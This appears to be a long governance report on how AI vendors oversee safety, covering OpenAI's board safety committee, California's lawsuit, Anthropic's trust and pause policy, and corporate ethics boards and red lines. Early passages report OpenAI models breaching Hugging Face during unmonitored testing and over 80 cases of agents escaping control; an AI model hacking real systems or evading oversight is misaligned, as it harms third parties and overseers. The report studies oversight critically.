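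Directors could also have asked which tests OpenAI was not monitoring. The company had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Directors need no special technical knowledge to ask for a list of unmonitored tests, though the list is only useful if the people who compile it are thorough.

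OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its summary gives the committee no role. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry in September, had already called the failure to take more drastic action "reckless", Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

#### What the committee may not have heard

According to California's complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 cases, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

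OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He described the company's response to the breach as extensive and transparent and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

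California is suing both OpenAI and the Foundation that was supposed to oversee the company's safety decisions. The suit concerns those decisions, and the official bringing it negotiated the Foundation's powers. It uses the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and asks the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, so a judge may require safeguards that the committee could have required itself. A trial may also reveal how many of the 80 incidents the committee knew about.

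Overseers who depend on executives for formal reports often learn the most from employees. OpenAI's directors heard of the unreviewed GPT-4 tests in India only because an employee mentioned them in a hallway. The dismissal of three OpenAI safety staff around the start of October therefore matters for oversight, whatever the reason for it. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which examined the incident independently.

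Their accounts conflict with the company's, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach. Korbak said the company told him verbally that he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR. The third employee, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email, but that the company had given her this access for recruiting. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The three wrote in a joint letter that colleagues were now afraid to speak up. If so, the committee has lost some of its best chances of hearing about problems early, even if every dismissal was justified.

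### Shared directors and missing staff

When Not For Private Gain reviewed the memorandum in September 2026, the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The coalition argued that one board can hardly oversee another independently when the two have nearly the same members.

Clause 8 partly resolves this because, on safety matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission. The Foundation's directors must also serve the mission, so a person on both boards should not face conflicting duties on those matters. Shared membership also lets the Foundation's directors hear what the company's directors hear. But the same people would have to notice their own mistakes. The memorandum requires directors on both boards to take yearly training on their duties, but the company's chief compliance officer gives it with outside lawyers.

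The directors' commercial ties are harder to excuse. By the coalition's count, six of the ten directors had business links to OpenAI or its market. Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer, and he was on the safety committee when Kolter became its chair in 2024. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, lead the banks Nubank and BNY, which are both OpenAI customers.

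A delay could cost several of these companies money, though a customer's chief executive doesn't necessarily want unsafe models and might be the first to suffer from one. Under the memorandum, OpenAI's own board decides whether such a tie compromises a director's independence. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site, reports that about two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held shares.

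The coalition's other main criticism was that the committee seemed to have no staff of its own. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and it had no chief executive. Taylor testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". On that view, the committee can rely on the company's researchers for technical work.

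Audit committees at listed companies similarly rely on the company's accountants for figures, but they also hire an outside auditor who reports directly to them. Nothing public shows that OpenAI's safety committee has an equivalent. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach, but they did so by arrangement with OpenAI and after the breach had happened.

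The Foundation could probably fix the staffing problem. Clause 13 requires the company to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The committee's lack of staff therefore suggests a choice by that board more than a gap in its powers. Most of the board's members also sit on the board of the company, which would have to pay for the staff.

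Outsiders can check little of this. The Not For Private Gain coalition reviewed 20 commitments in the agreements with the two attorneys general. It judged OpenAI compliant with five and could only presume compliance with eight. One of those eight is the committee's approval right, which the coalition could not verify because the contract that creates it is not public. OpenAI has also not explained publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" matter, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need the committee's approval. In November 2025, the coalition had welcomed the mission-only rule as "a critical foundational requirement". Ten months later, it cited the breach and listed that rule as one of three commitments with which OpenAI was potentially not complying. This seems too strong on the public evidence, because poor monitoring does not show that a director put profit first.

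OpenAI has answered these criticisms mostly indirectly, through Kolter and Taylor's testimony, its published reports on the breach, and a new appointment.

### What changed after the breach

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making models behave as people intend, and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. The Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and argued that people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions strengthen its governance.

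Reports differ on Christiano's position at the company. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reports that he is joining the boards of both organisations, but the OpenAI Foundation states that he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation is more likely to be right, since it made the appointment. Clause 14 required a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board, so a full seat on the company's board would have disqualified him. As an observer, he can listen to the company's directors without being one.

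The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement, about six weeks before the deadline, but calls it the bare minimum. Two of the Foundation's eleven directors are now independent of the company's board, and the other nine could outvote them. The appointment probably makes more difference on the committee. Christiano can question a test result on technical grounds, which gives the committee some of the expertise it would otherwise have to get from the company's staff. But he is one part-time member and cannot replace a team that reads the reports full time.

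The memorandum also requires the company to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The first was due in late October 2026. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to explain in it when the committee had delayed models, what staff the committee had and what executives had told the committee before the breach. No such report was easy to find in early December, which does not prove that OpenAI missed the deadline. A buyer who wants to know whether the committee works can ask OpenAI for the report and check it for those three answers.

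### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023, Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees can use a special class of shares to elect some of the company's directors, rising over time to a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The directors they have chosen include Jay Kreps, a software executive who joined the board in 2024, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, who joined in 2025.

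For most releases, the trust's power is indirect. Trustees who thought Anthropic was becoming reckless could elect different directors, who could then replace the chief executive. That might take months, which is too slow to stop a release that takes days. However, if a risk report relies heavily on the danger from competitors' models, the trustees can reject it before the company goes ahead.

On paper, the trustees get better information than OpenAI's committee because they receive the risk reports and the internal criticism directly, whether or not the board discusses them. But executives still oversee the work that goes into the reports. Anthropic has said little publicly about whether the trustees have staff who could investigate a problem that comes up between reports.

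The trust's main advantage is that its trustees have no financial interest in the company, but keeping them free of other conflicts has been difficult. Of the first five, Jason Matheny left within months to avoid a possible conflict with his work at RAND, a policy research organisation, and Paul Christiano left in 2024 to join the US government's AI safety institute. OpenAI's Foundation later appointed Christiano. That both companies wanted him is reassuring, but it also suggests that few people have the necessary knowledge and no stake in a vendor.

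Critics' most serious objection is that stockholders can change the trust's terms. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic said that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could do this without the trustees' consent, but it did not give the percentage. Anthropic defended this as a safeguard for an untested design, in case the trustees proved incompetent or quarreled and the structure needed repair.

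That worry is reasonable, but letting a large supermajority of investors change the trust gives power to people who would lose money from a long delay. Such a majority is hard to assemble over an ordinary disagreement, but it would be easier in a crisis if nearly every investor believed the trustees were destroying the company, as many at OpenAI believed of its directors in November 2023. Trustees who know this may avoid a fight they expect to lose. California's memorandum protects OpenAI's committee better in this respect because investors cannot cancel the memorandum, however many of them agree. Anthropic would have a stronger claim to independent oversight if changing the trust also required the consent of someone outside the company who owns no shares.

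### Alphabet's AGI Futures Council

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has an AGI Futures Council whose advice executives can reject, so the council cannot overrule them, however knowledgeable its members are. It can still be useful if it identifies problems early and the directors read its advice. It would be more useful to outsiders if Alphabet published the advice and explained any decision not to follow it.

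At Alphabet, only the board of directors can overrule the chief executive on a release. The directors answer to stockholders, and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. If both founders wanted a model released, they could replace the directors who objected.

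## Ethics boards and internal review of projects

Directors rarely look at individual products. A tool that ranks patients for treatment or screens job applicants can do a lot of harm while staying far below the thresholds in a safety framework. If the vendor reviews such a tool on ethical grounds at all, an ethics board or internal review office usually does it.

People use "ethical review" for three arrangements with very different powers. An outside advisory board is made up of academics, campaigners or former officials who meet a few times a year and comment on what the company shows them. An internal review office is made up of employees who review projects during development and can often attach conditions to them. A research ethics committee, like those at universities and hospitals, decides whether a study on people may begin.

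Of the three, only the research ethics committee normally has a legal veto. In the United States, this committee is called an institutional review board, and it must approve most federally funded research on people. It needs at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution, and the institution's officials cannot overrule its rejection of a study. A vendor's managers can usually overrule their ethics board or close it.

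The university model is also narrow. It protects the people who take part in a study, and under the federal rules the committee should not consider the long-range effects of applying the findings. A hiring system tested on willing volunteers could easily pass review and then reject good applicants for years. A vendor that copied the model exactly would overlook most of the people its products affect.

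### Five choices in designing a board

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) describe the choices a company has to make about the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision rules and resources. They regard such a board as an extra layer of protection, because most of what it does supports or repeats work that others in the company already do.

An ethics board that advises the directors on research priorities, partnerships and investors can influence the company's largest decisions. But it cannot force the directors to act, so it depends on their willingness to hear about risk. A board that reviews individual releases can still prevent harm, but its members need technical knowledge and plenty of time to do this well. A board can also help with risk assessments, but other teams may check less carefully if they expect it to catch their mistakes.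 It could also check the company's risk management, interpret its ethics principles and hear from whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues find the whistleblowing role promising but warn that a board could easily make matters worse.

An ethics board can be external or internal, and the choice involves a tradeoff between independence and knowledge of the company. An external board is a separate legal entity with a contract, so it can bind the company and its members can put the public first. However, few companies want to give up that much control, and outsiders take longer to learn how the company works. Employees on an internal board know whom to ask for information, but management can disband the board, and they risk their careers by arguing against a profitable product.

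The first appointments matter most, since a bad choice can make the whole board fail. If the board picks its own later members, it is harder for the company to influence. Small boards talk more easily and agree sooner, but one member's conflict of interest does more damage. Executives listen more to senior people, but senior people are harder to recruit and often leave the work to juniors. Full-time members could study cases properly, but qualified people usually have other jobs. Schuett and colleagues would let members be removed only for a serious reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never because of how they decided a case.

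Seemingly minor decision rules can leave an ethics board unable to act. If the required majority is too large, the board will tend to do nothing, and if only the company can call a special meeting, the board cannot respond to an emergency. A contract can make the board's decisions binding, but the most a company legally risks by ignoring them is having to pay for breaking the contract. A company could also let its directors override the ethics board with an equally large majority. Members of a purely advisory board can still publish their advice or resign.

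An ethics board's resources include money, information and outside experts. A company that pays the board directly can use the money as leverage, so funding the board through a trust, several years ahead, is safer. Like a board safety committee, an ethics board should check what managers tell it against reports from employees, internal auditors and outside reviewers. A board that hires its own experts gets a second opinion, but their work may duplicate a check the company has already paid for.

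Three boards that Schuett and colleagues describe made these choices differently.

| | Google's advisory council | Axon's ethics board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI in general | Policing technology | Posts on Facebook and Instagram |
| Members | 8 | 11 | 22 |
| Time | Four meetings a year planned | Two official meetings a year, with contact in between | Part-time work |
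| Binding decisions | No | No | Yes, on individual content decisions |

In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board appeared to be the only ethics board that could make binding decisions. Meta funds a trust, the trust funds a company, and that company contracts with the board's members, who have an annual budget of $20 million. Axon paid the members of its ethics board $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. Meta's board rules on whether particular posts stay up, and any one of those rulings costs the company little. A board that could stop a new AI model would threaten far more revenue, which probably explains why AI vendors have not copied Meta's arrangement.

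### How the Google and Axon boards failed

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and ended it on 4 April. Employees objected to two of the eight members: Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, whose record on transgender rights and immigration they criticised. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against James, and Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher on the council, announced his resignation on Twitter. Google said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment".

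The council never met, so its collapse is poor evidence about whether outside advice improves products. It does support the suggestion by Schuett and colleagues that a special committee with enough time and expertise should usually choose the first members. Google might still have wanted a conservative on a council about public values, but such a committee could at least have heard the objections before the announcement.

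Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, took its ethics board's advice for a time. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In the spring of 2022 a majority of the board advised against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, without consulting the board about the plan, Axon announced it would develop Taser drones for use in schools.

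Nine of the eleven members resigned, saying they had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner. Rick Smith, the chief executive, had paused the project the day before they announced their resignations. The threat of a public walkout probably contributed to the pause, although Axon also faced wide outside criticism. Members can use that threat only once, and the resignations effectively ended the board. Later that year, Axon set up a new council to comment on a limited number of products.

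Axon's ethics board had good members, met regularly and had a record of being heard. But it had no right to see a project before the company announced it, and a chief executive in a hurry could bypass it.

### One product's route through Microsoft's review

An internal office can avoid that problem if product teams must submit their work before release. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI runs one of the better-documented review systems. One of its published cases is Smart Impression, a tool that uses a radiologist's findings to draft the "impression", the summary at the end of a radiology report.

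A Microsoft product team starts with an impact assessment, in which it writes down what a system is for and whom it could affect. The team also considers unsupported uses, which Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) defines as foreseeable uses that the company did not design or evaluate the system for, or that it recommends customers avoid. For a tool like Smart Impression, an unsupported use might be producing reports with no radiologist involved.

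The team must notify the office if the foreseeable use or misuse of a system meets any of three criteria, which Microsoft calls triggers for a "sensitive use":

- it could have serious consequences for someone's legal status or life opportunities, as when a system decides who gets healthcare first;
- it could cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- it could restrict or undermine human rights, as when cameras in public spaces limit people's freedom to assemble.

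Because misuse counts, a team should not be able to avoid review by describing only the harmless purpose of its product.

Smart Impression needed review because it used generative AI to support medical decisions. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes reviewers with backgrounds in engineering, law, security and social science, who can also consult a panel of specialists in fields such as human rights and privacy. The reviewers and the product team identified the risk that Smart Impression's drafts would include something absent from the radiologist's findings.

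The reviewers issued requirements, and the product team responded with several safeguards. The feature is off by default. A radiologist has to request a draft, then review and approve it before it can enter the patient's record. Users can report problems, and Microsoft supplies documentation on the tool's limits. More than 100 radiologists then tried the tool on 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits. More than a quarter of the drafts needed larger changes or went unused, so the approval step seems worthwhile.

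A team with a sensitive use has to ask first and may be allowed to go ahead, often with requirements beyond Microsoft's ordinary rules. A restricted use is one that the office has already limited by a specific rule, typically on developing or deploying the system, and that rule may already prohibit a team's project. For example, Microsoft created new restricted uses to match practices that European law bans, such as social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour and treats them accordingly.

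#### How many cases, and how many refusals

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists more than 450 sensitive-use submissions between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly a quarter of the more than 1,900 received since 2019. More than 30% of the year's cases involved agents or other systems that act with some autonomy. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences. In 2024, generative AI accounted for 77% of cases.

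The section on sensitive uses has no figure for projects that reviewers refused or teams withdrew. This is a serious gap, because the 450 reviews could have been careful decisions or mere sign-offs. A refusal count would also be hard to interpret, since a strict office might refuse very little if teams learned not to submit bad ideas. But buyers would still learn much more from that count, together with the number of projects sent back for changes, than from the number of reviews.

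The review cases Microsoft has published mostly concern conditions placed on its products. Copilot Voice, which lets users talk to Microsoft's chatbot, was reviewed in 2024, and its team added a mechanism that blocks speech that differs too much from the approved voices, so the system can't easily imitate a real person. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars in a customer's Microsoft account, qualified for review because it can act on its own. It asks for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. It also refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance, so it would not suit an employer who wants it for that purpose.

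Copilot Health answers questions using a person's medical records. The review identified two main risks: answers without a credible source, and answers without enough information about the user. The team built the product to favour credible sources and ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians evaluated it, and in May 2026 Microsoft released it only to selected American adults.

Of these cases, Smart Impression is the best evidence that reviewers changed something, because Microsoft links the safeguards to requirements the reviewers issued. In the Cowork and Health cases, Microsoft describes what the product team did but does not separate what reviewers demanded from what the team had already planned.

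Clear refusals are easier to find outside the reports. In April 2019 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had declined to supply face recognition to a California police agency that wanted to run a check on everyone its officers stopped. He expected the system to misidentify women and people from minorities more often, which would lead officers to detain innocent people.

#### What the 2026 rewrite changed

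Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is the internal rulebook behind these reviews. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite it for 2026. The new version has separate requirements for models, platforms on which customers build, and finished applications. In each category, core requirements apply to everything, while others apply only in particular situations, such as when a system acts as an agent or holds emotionally sensitive conversations. Microsoft says in *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) that this structure lets it update the situation-specific rules as capabilities and risks change.

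For the first time, the Standard also covers Microsoft when it deploys other companies' AI applications. Before such a deployment, staff check whether the use is sensitive or restricted. Restricted uses cannot proceed, and reviewers decide what further precautions sensitive uses need.

Another new part is a Sensitive Interactions Policy for systems that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. It requires teams to limit humanlike behaviour and discourage emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. The three older triggers could easily miss these harms, because a lonely teenager may come to depend on a chatbot even if no single conversation looks dangerous.

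Microsoft has also automated the first step of its review for generative AI. It assessed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features over the same year. Employees answer a few factual questions, and the system directs them to the requirements that apply. This is a sensible way to handle so many launches, and Microsoft has added quality checks. But the answers still come from people who want to launch, which was also the weakness in OpenAI's handling of GPT-4 Turbo.

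### Google DeepMind and IBM

Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. In March 2026, the company's *Responsibility & Safety* page named Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, as co-chairs. The council advises and works with teams on the company's "highest impact work". A separate AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, works with the first council on extreme risks from future systems.

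An earlier example is DeepMind's internal review committee, which The Next Web (2023) described as a group of researchers, ethicists, engineers, security specialists and policy staff who met regularly. They discussed how to spread a technology's benefits, whether research should change direction, and which projects needed outside advice. Schuett and colleagues credit the committee with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts, including biosecurity specialists, before making the system and its predictions widely available. In that case the committee helped the company decide how to release something useful, and did not have to stop a product that would have earned money.

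The Responsibility and Safety Council's power over releases is doubtful. Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) names Launch Review as the forum that approves model releases, and leaves the council out of its list of governance forums. The council's formal role is to advise, whereas Microsoft's reviewers set requirements. It may still influence Launch Review informally, and its co-chairs were senior enough to be heard.

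IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses, has given its AI Ethics Board more formal authority. *Responsible Use of Technology* (World Economic Forum, 2021) describes the arrangement. Staff in each business unit identify projects that may raise concerns and refer them to the board, whose members come from across the company. A committee of senior executives oversees the board and hears the hardest cases. IBM therefore has more people close enough to a project to notice a problem than it would with a purely central office, but they also work for the unit that wants the sale.

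Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, IBM's ethics board turned down a client's request for a face-recognition system that could spot fevers and missing masks. *Money, mimicry and mind control* (Jeffrey Dastin and Paresh Dave, Reuters, 2021) reports that the board declined because people could do the checks by hand with less intrusion on privacy. This was a good reason, and the board reached it by asking whether the client needed AI at all, a question that testing the system's accuracy would not have addressed.

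### Teams that companies closed or moved

Management can reorganise an internal team at any time, and large vendors have done so repeatedly. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the last seven members of its Ethics and Society team, which had once had about 30, according to the newsletter Platformer. Microsoft said it remained committed to responsible AI and had invested in other staff working on it, including the Office of Responsible AI. Former members of the team told Platformer that their job had been to show designers how the office's principles applied to a particular product. The office survived, but designers lost that help. The layoffs came as Microsoft was hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products.

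OpenAI has closed several teams with overlapping purposes. It announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Less than a year later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would spread the work across its research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In October 2024, as Miles Brundage left the company, OpenAI also disbanded the AGI Readiness team he led, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for more capable AI.

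OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. Its six or seven members were supposed to help employees and the public understand the company's mission and the effects of AI. Platformer reported that OpenAI had moved them to other jobs and made their leader, Josh Achiam, its "chief futurist". A spokesperson called this a routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company.

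That explanation is plausible for such a small team. Critics who treat every closure as the loss of a safety check overstate the case, since none of these OpenAI teams decided on releases, and the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee continued without them. But the teams employed people whose main job was to think about problems product staff had no time for. Moving these people to other teams can put them closer to the work, as OpenAI argued about Superalignment, or it can leave them with a manager who needs them for the next launch. A company could show which happened by reporting, a year later, how many people still do the original work.

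Google has reorganised its AI responsibility teams in opposite directions within two and a half years. In April 2024, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced that the company was moving responsible AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind, to bring them closer to where staff build the models. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would move from DeepMind to the global affairs organisation in early September, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work.

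Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to find risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they worried about access. Global affairs is an odd place for independent reviewers, because its job is to protect the company's position with governments and the public. Leaving DeepMind could in principle make reviewers more independent, since they would no longer answer to the people whose models they examine. But a reviewer in global affairs may feel pressure to treat a risk as a publicity problem, and will probably have to ask for information that a colleague inside DeepMind would already have seen. If Google wanted distance from the developers, it would have been better to have the team report to the board or to internal audit.

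### Whether ethics staff can change products

Interviews in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, suggest that technology workers whose job is to bring ethics into product development often can't do so. The interviewees struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and to express ethical gains in the metrics managers used to judge success. Because they had no formal power, they had to persuade colleagues, and frequent reorganisations forced them to rebuild the relationships they relied on. Those who raised problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

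Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021) and found that companies commonly responded to outside pressure, such as bad press, instead of looking for problems early. Engineers outside ethics teams also struggle to get ethical concerns resolved. David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about their own concerns for *It's about Power* (2023). Even engineers with good jobs and scarce skills often lacked the power to resolve them, and some kept quiet for fear of losing income or immigration status.

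These studies are small, and people with frustrating experiences may be more willing to take part. They describe many companies without measuring how often objections succeeded. But they all found that it helps to require teams to consult reviewers before launch, so that reviewers don't have to rely on goodwill. Microsoft's notification rule gives its staff that advantage.

No such rule seems to have helped employees who opposed Google's April 2026 agreement to let the Pentagon use its technology. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes trying to stop the deal. He raised the matter over lunch with Jeff Dean, then the chief scientist. He also messaged the chief executive and proposed a framework that he says nobody evaluated. Senior managers had assured staff that Google would not give way. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees publicly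 said they had resigned over the deal. Turner is one unhappy participant, and executives may have considered his arguments without telling him. Even so, he had no formal way to make anyone answer a serious objection, so he had to look for a sympathetic executive.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics accuse a company of "ethics washing" when it adopts principles, boards or review processes mainly to improve its reputation or discourage regulation. The charge is hard to prove because it concerns motives. A company can want good publicity and still let its reviewers stop a bad project, so it makes more sense to ask what its reviews have changed.

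Ethical review is not always for show, because it has changed some of what companies sell and how. Besides the IBM case, Reuters reported that Google's cloud business spent weeks in 2020 considering a financial firm's request for AI to help decide whom to lend to, and turned it down for fear of perpetuating racial and gender bias. Microsoft let customers create synthetic copies of voices, but only with restrictions that included checking the speaker's consent. Axon gave up face recognition on its cameras for a time at its ethics board's urging. A buyer whose radiologists have to approve every draft from Smart Impression benefits from review each day.

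Most of these decisions cost the vendor little. IBM and Google each lost one contract, and a condition such as human approval makes a product safer while still letting the company sell it. Companies also chose which of these cases to make public. When executives cared a great deal about a project, as with Axon's drones or Google's work for the Pentagon, objections from board members and staff had much less influence. Axon paused its drones only after a public outcry.

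The evidence fits a narrower criticism than ethics washing. Reviewers seem fairly good at improving a product the company has already decided to build, and at refusing the occasional customer, but they have much less influence over which markets the company enters or how fast it launches. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool can therefore be somewhat reassured by a strong review office, but someone worried about a vendor's military contracts or its race with competitors can expect little from one unless its members see the plan early and somebody outside the executive team has to answer their objections.

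## Red lines: what a vendor says it will never do, and what makes that hold

A red line is a use or action that a vendor says it will refuse whatever the expected benefit. It should settle the decision before a customer asks, because ethical reviewers have little influence over a contract that executives badly want. A vendor that promises never to build weapons and then builds one has crossed its red line, even if it had an excellent reason.

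Capability thresholds and default rules resemble red lines, but neither is an absolute ban. A vendor can still sell a model that crosses a capability threshold if it adds stronger safeguards, and it can make an exception to a default rule for a customer it trusts. When OpenAI prepared Astra for release, for example, it reserved the model's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to others doing defensive work, while refusing everyone else.

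A company can turn a threshold into a red line by promising never to train or release a model beyond it without adequate safeguards. This commits the company to stopping if the safeguards are inadequate, however much business it loses. Anthropic and OpenAI both made such promises. They are harder to keep than a ban on one product, because keeping them could interrupt the company's main business.

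A published line is worth more if it is specific, if the company cannot easily change it, if any change must be announced, and if breaking it has serious consequences for the company. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles, is not specific enough. In it, the company promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to report what it had done to prepare for this, since the company had given little sign of how it regards the promise. Until OpenAI explains what counts as "close", nobody can show that it has broken the promise.

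Three other promises are specific enough to test.

| | Google's ban on weapons, 2018–2025 | Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–2026 | OpenAI's promise to halt, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it specific? | Mostly, but it covered only technology whose main purpose was to injure people | Partly; Anthropic judged whether its own safeguards were adequate | Partly; OpenAI defined the dangerous abilities but not the safeguards |
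| Who can change it? | Google's management | The board, after consulting the trust | The company's leadership |
| Must the company announce a change? | The principles did not require it | Yes, with a record of what changed | Yes, if a competitor's release is the reason |

None of the three documents set a penalty for the company if it broke the promise.

### Google's pledges on weapons and surveillance

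In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published its AI Principles, listing four kinds of application it would not pursue: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose went against international law and human rights. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, wrote that Google would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

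Google's weapons pledge clearly covered a missile guidance system. It probably did not cover a general cloud service that an army also used to choose targets, because injuring people was not the service's main purpose. The surveillance pledge was even vaguer, because Google did not say which norms it meant.

The pledges may have cost Google some business. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so it might have withdrawn anyway.

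On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote in a company blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The post did not mention the removal, which reporters noticed by comparing the old page with the new one. Under the new principles, Google looks for projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and promises human oversight and respect for international law.

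A company that weighs benefits against risks has no red line, because a large enough benefit can justify any project. Hassabis and Manyika had a reasonable case for supplying some weapons, since a democracy under attack needs them and somebody has to make them. Their case is a much weaker explanation for why Google dropped its surveillance pledge, which had ruled out only surveillance that broke international norms.

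Google made its agreement with the Pentagon fourteen months later. The employees who objected could no longer cite a published promise and had to argue from first principles.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

From 2023 Anthropic promised, in the words of its change log, "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The promise applied regardless of what other developers did, except that from October 2024 a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

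Anthropic had already loosened some of the rules around this promise. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first applied the standard to a model. All three changes made the policy easier to meet, though Anthropic had a plausible reason for each. For example, staff had been repeating tests to meet the three-month deadline when they could have been improving them.

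The rewrite of February 2026 went much further. Anthropic's argument for it has four steps:

1. The risk of catastrophe depends on what several AI developers do, and society should care about the total.
2. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace.
3. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
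4. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe, so a careful developer should not promise one unconditionally.

Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

#### What replaced the promise

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that the industry make even well-funded attackers unlikely to succeed in misusing or stealing it. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

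Appendix A of the policy contains what remains of the promise to delay. It applies in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
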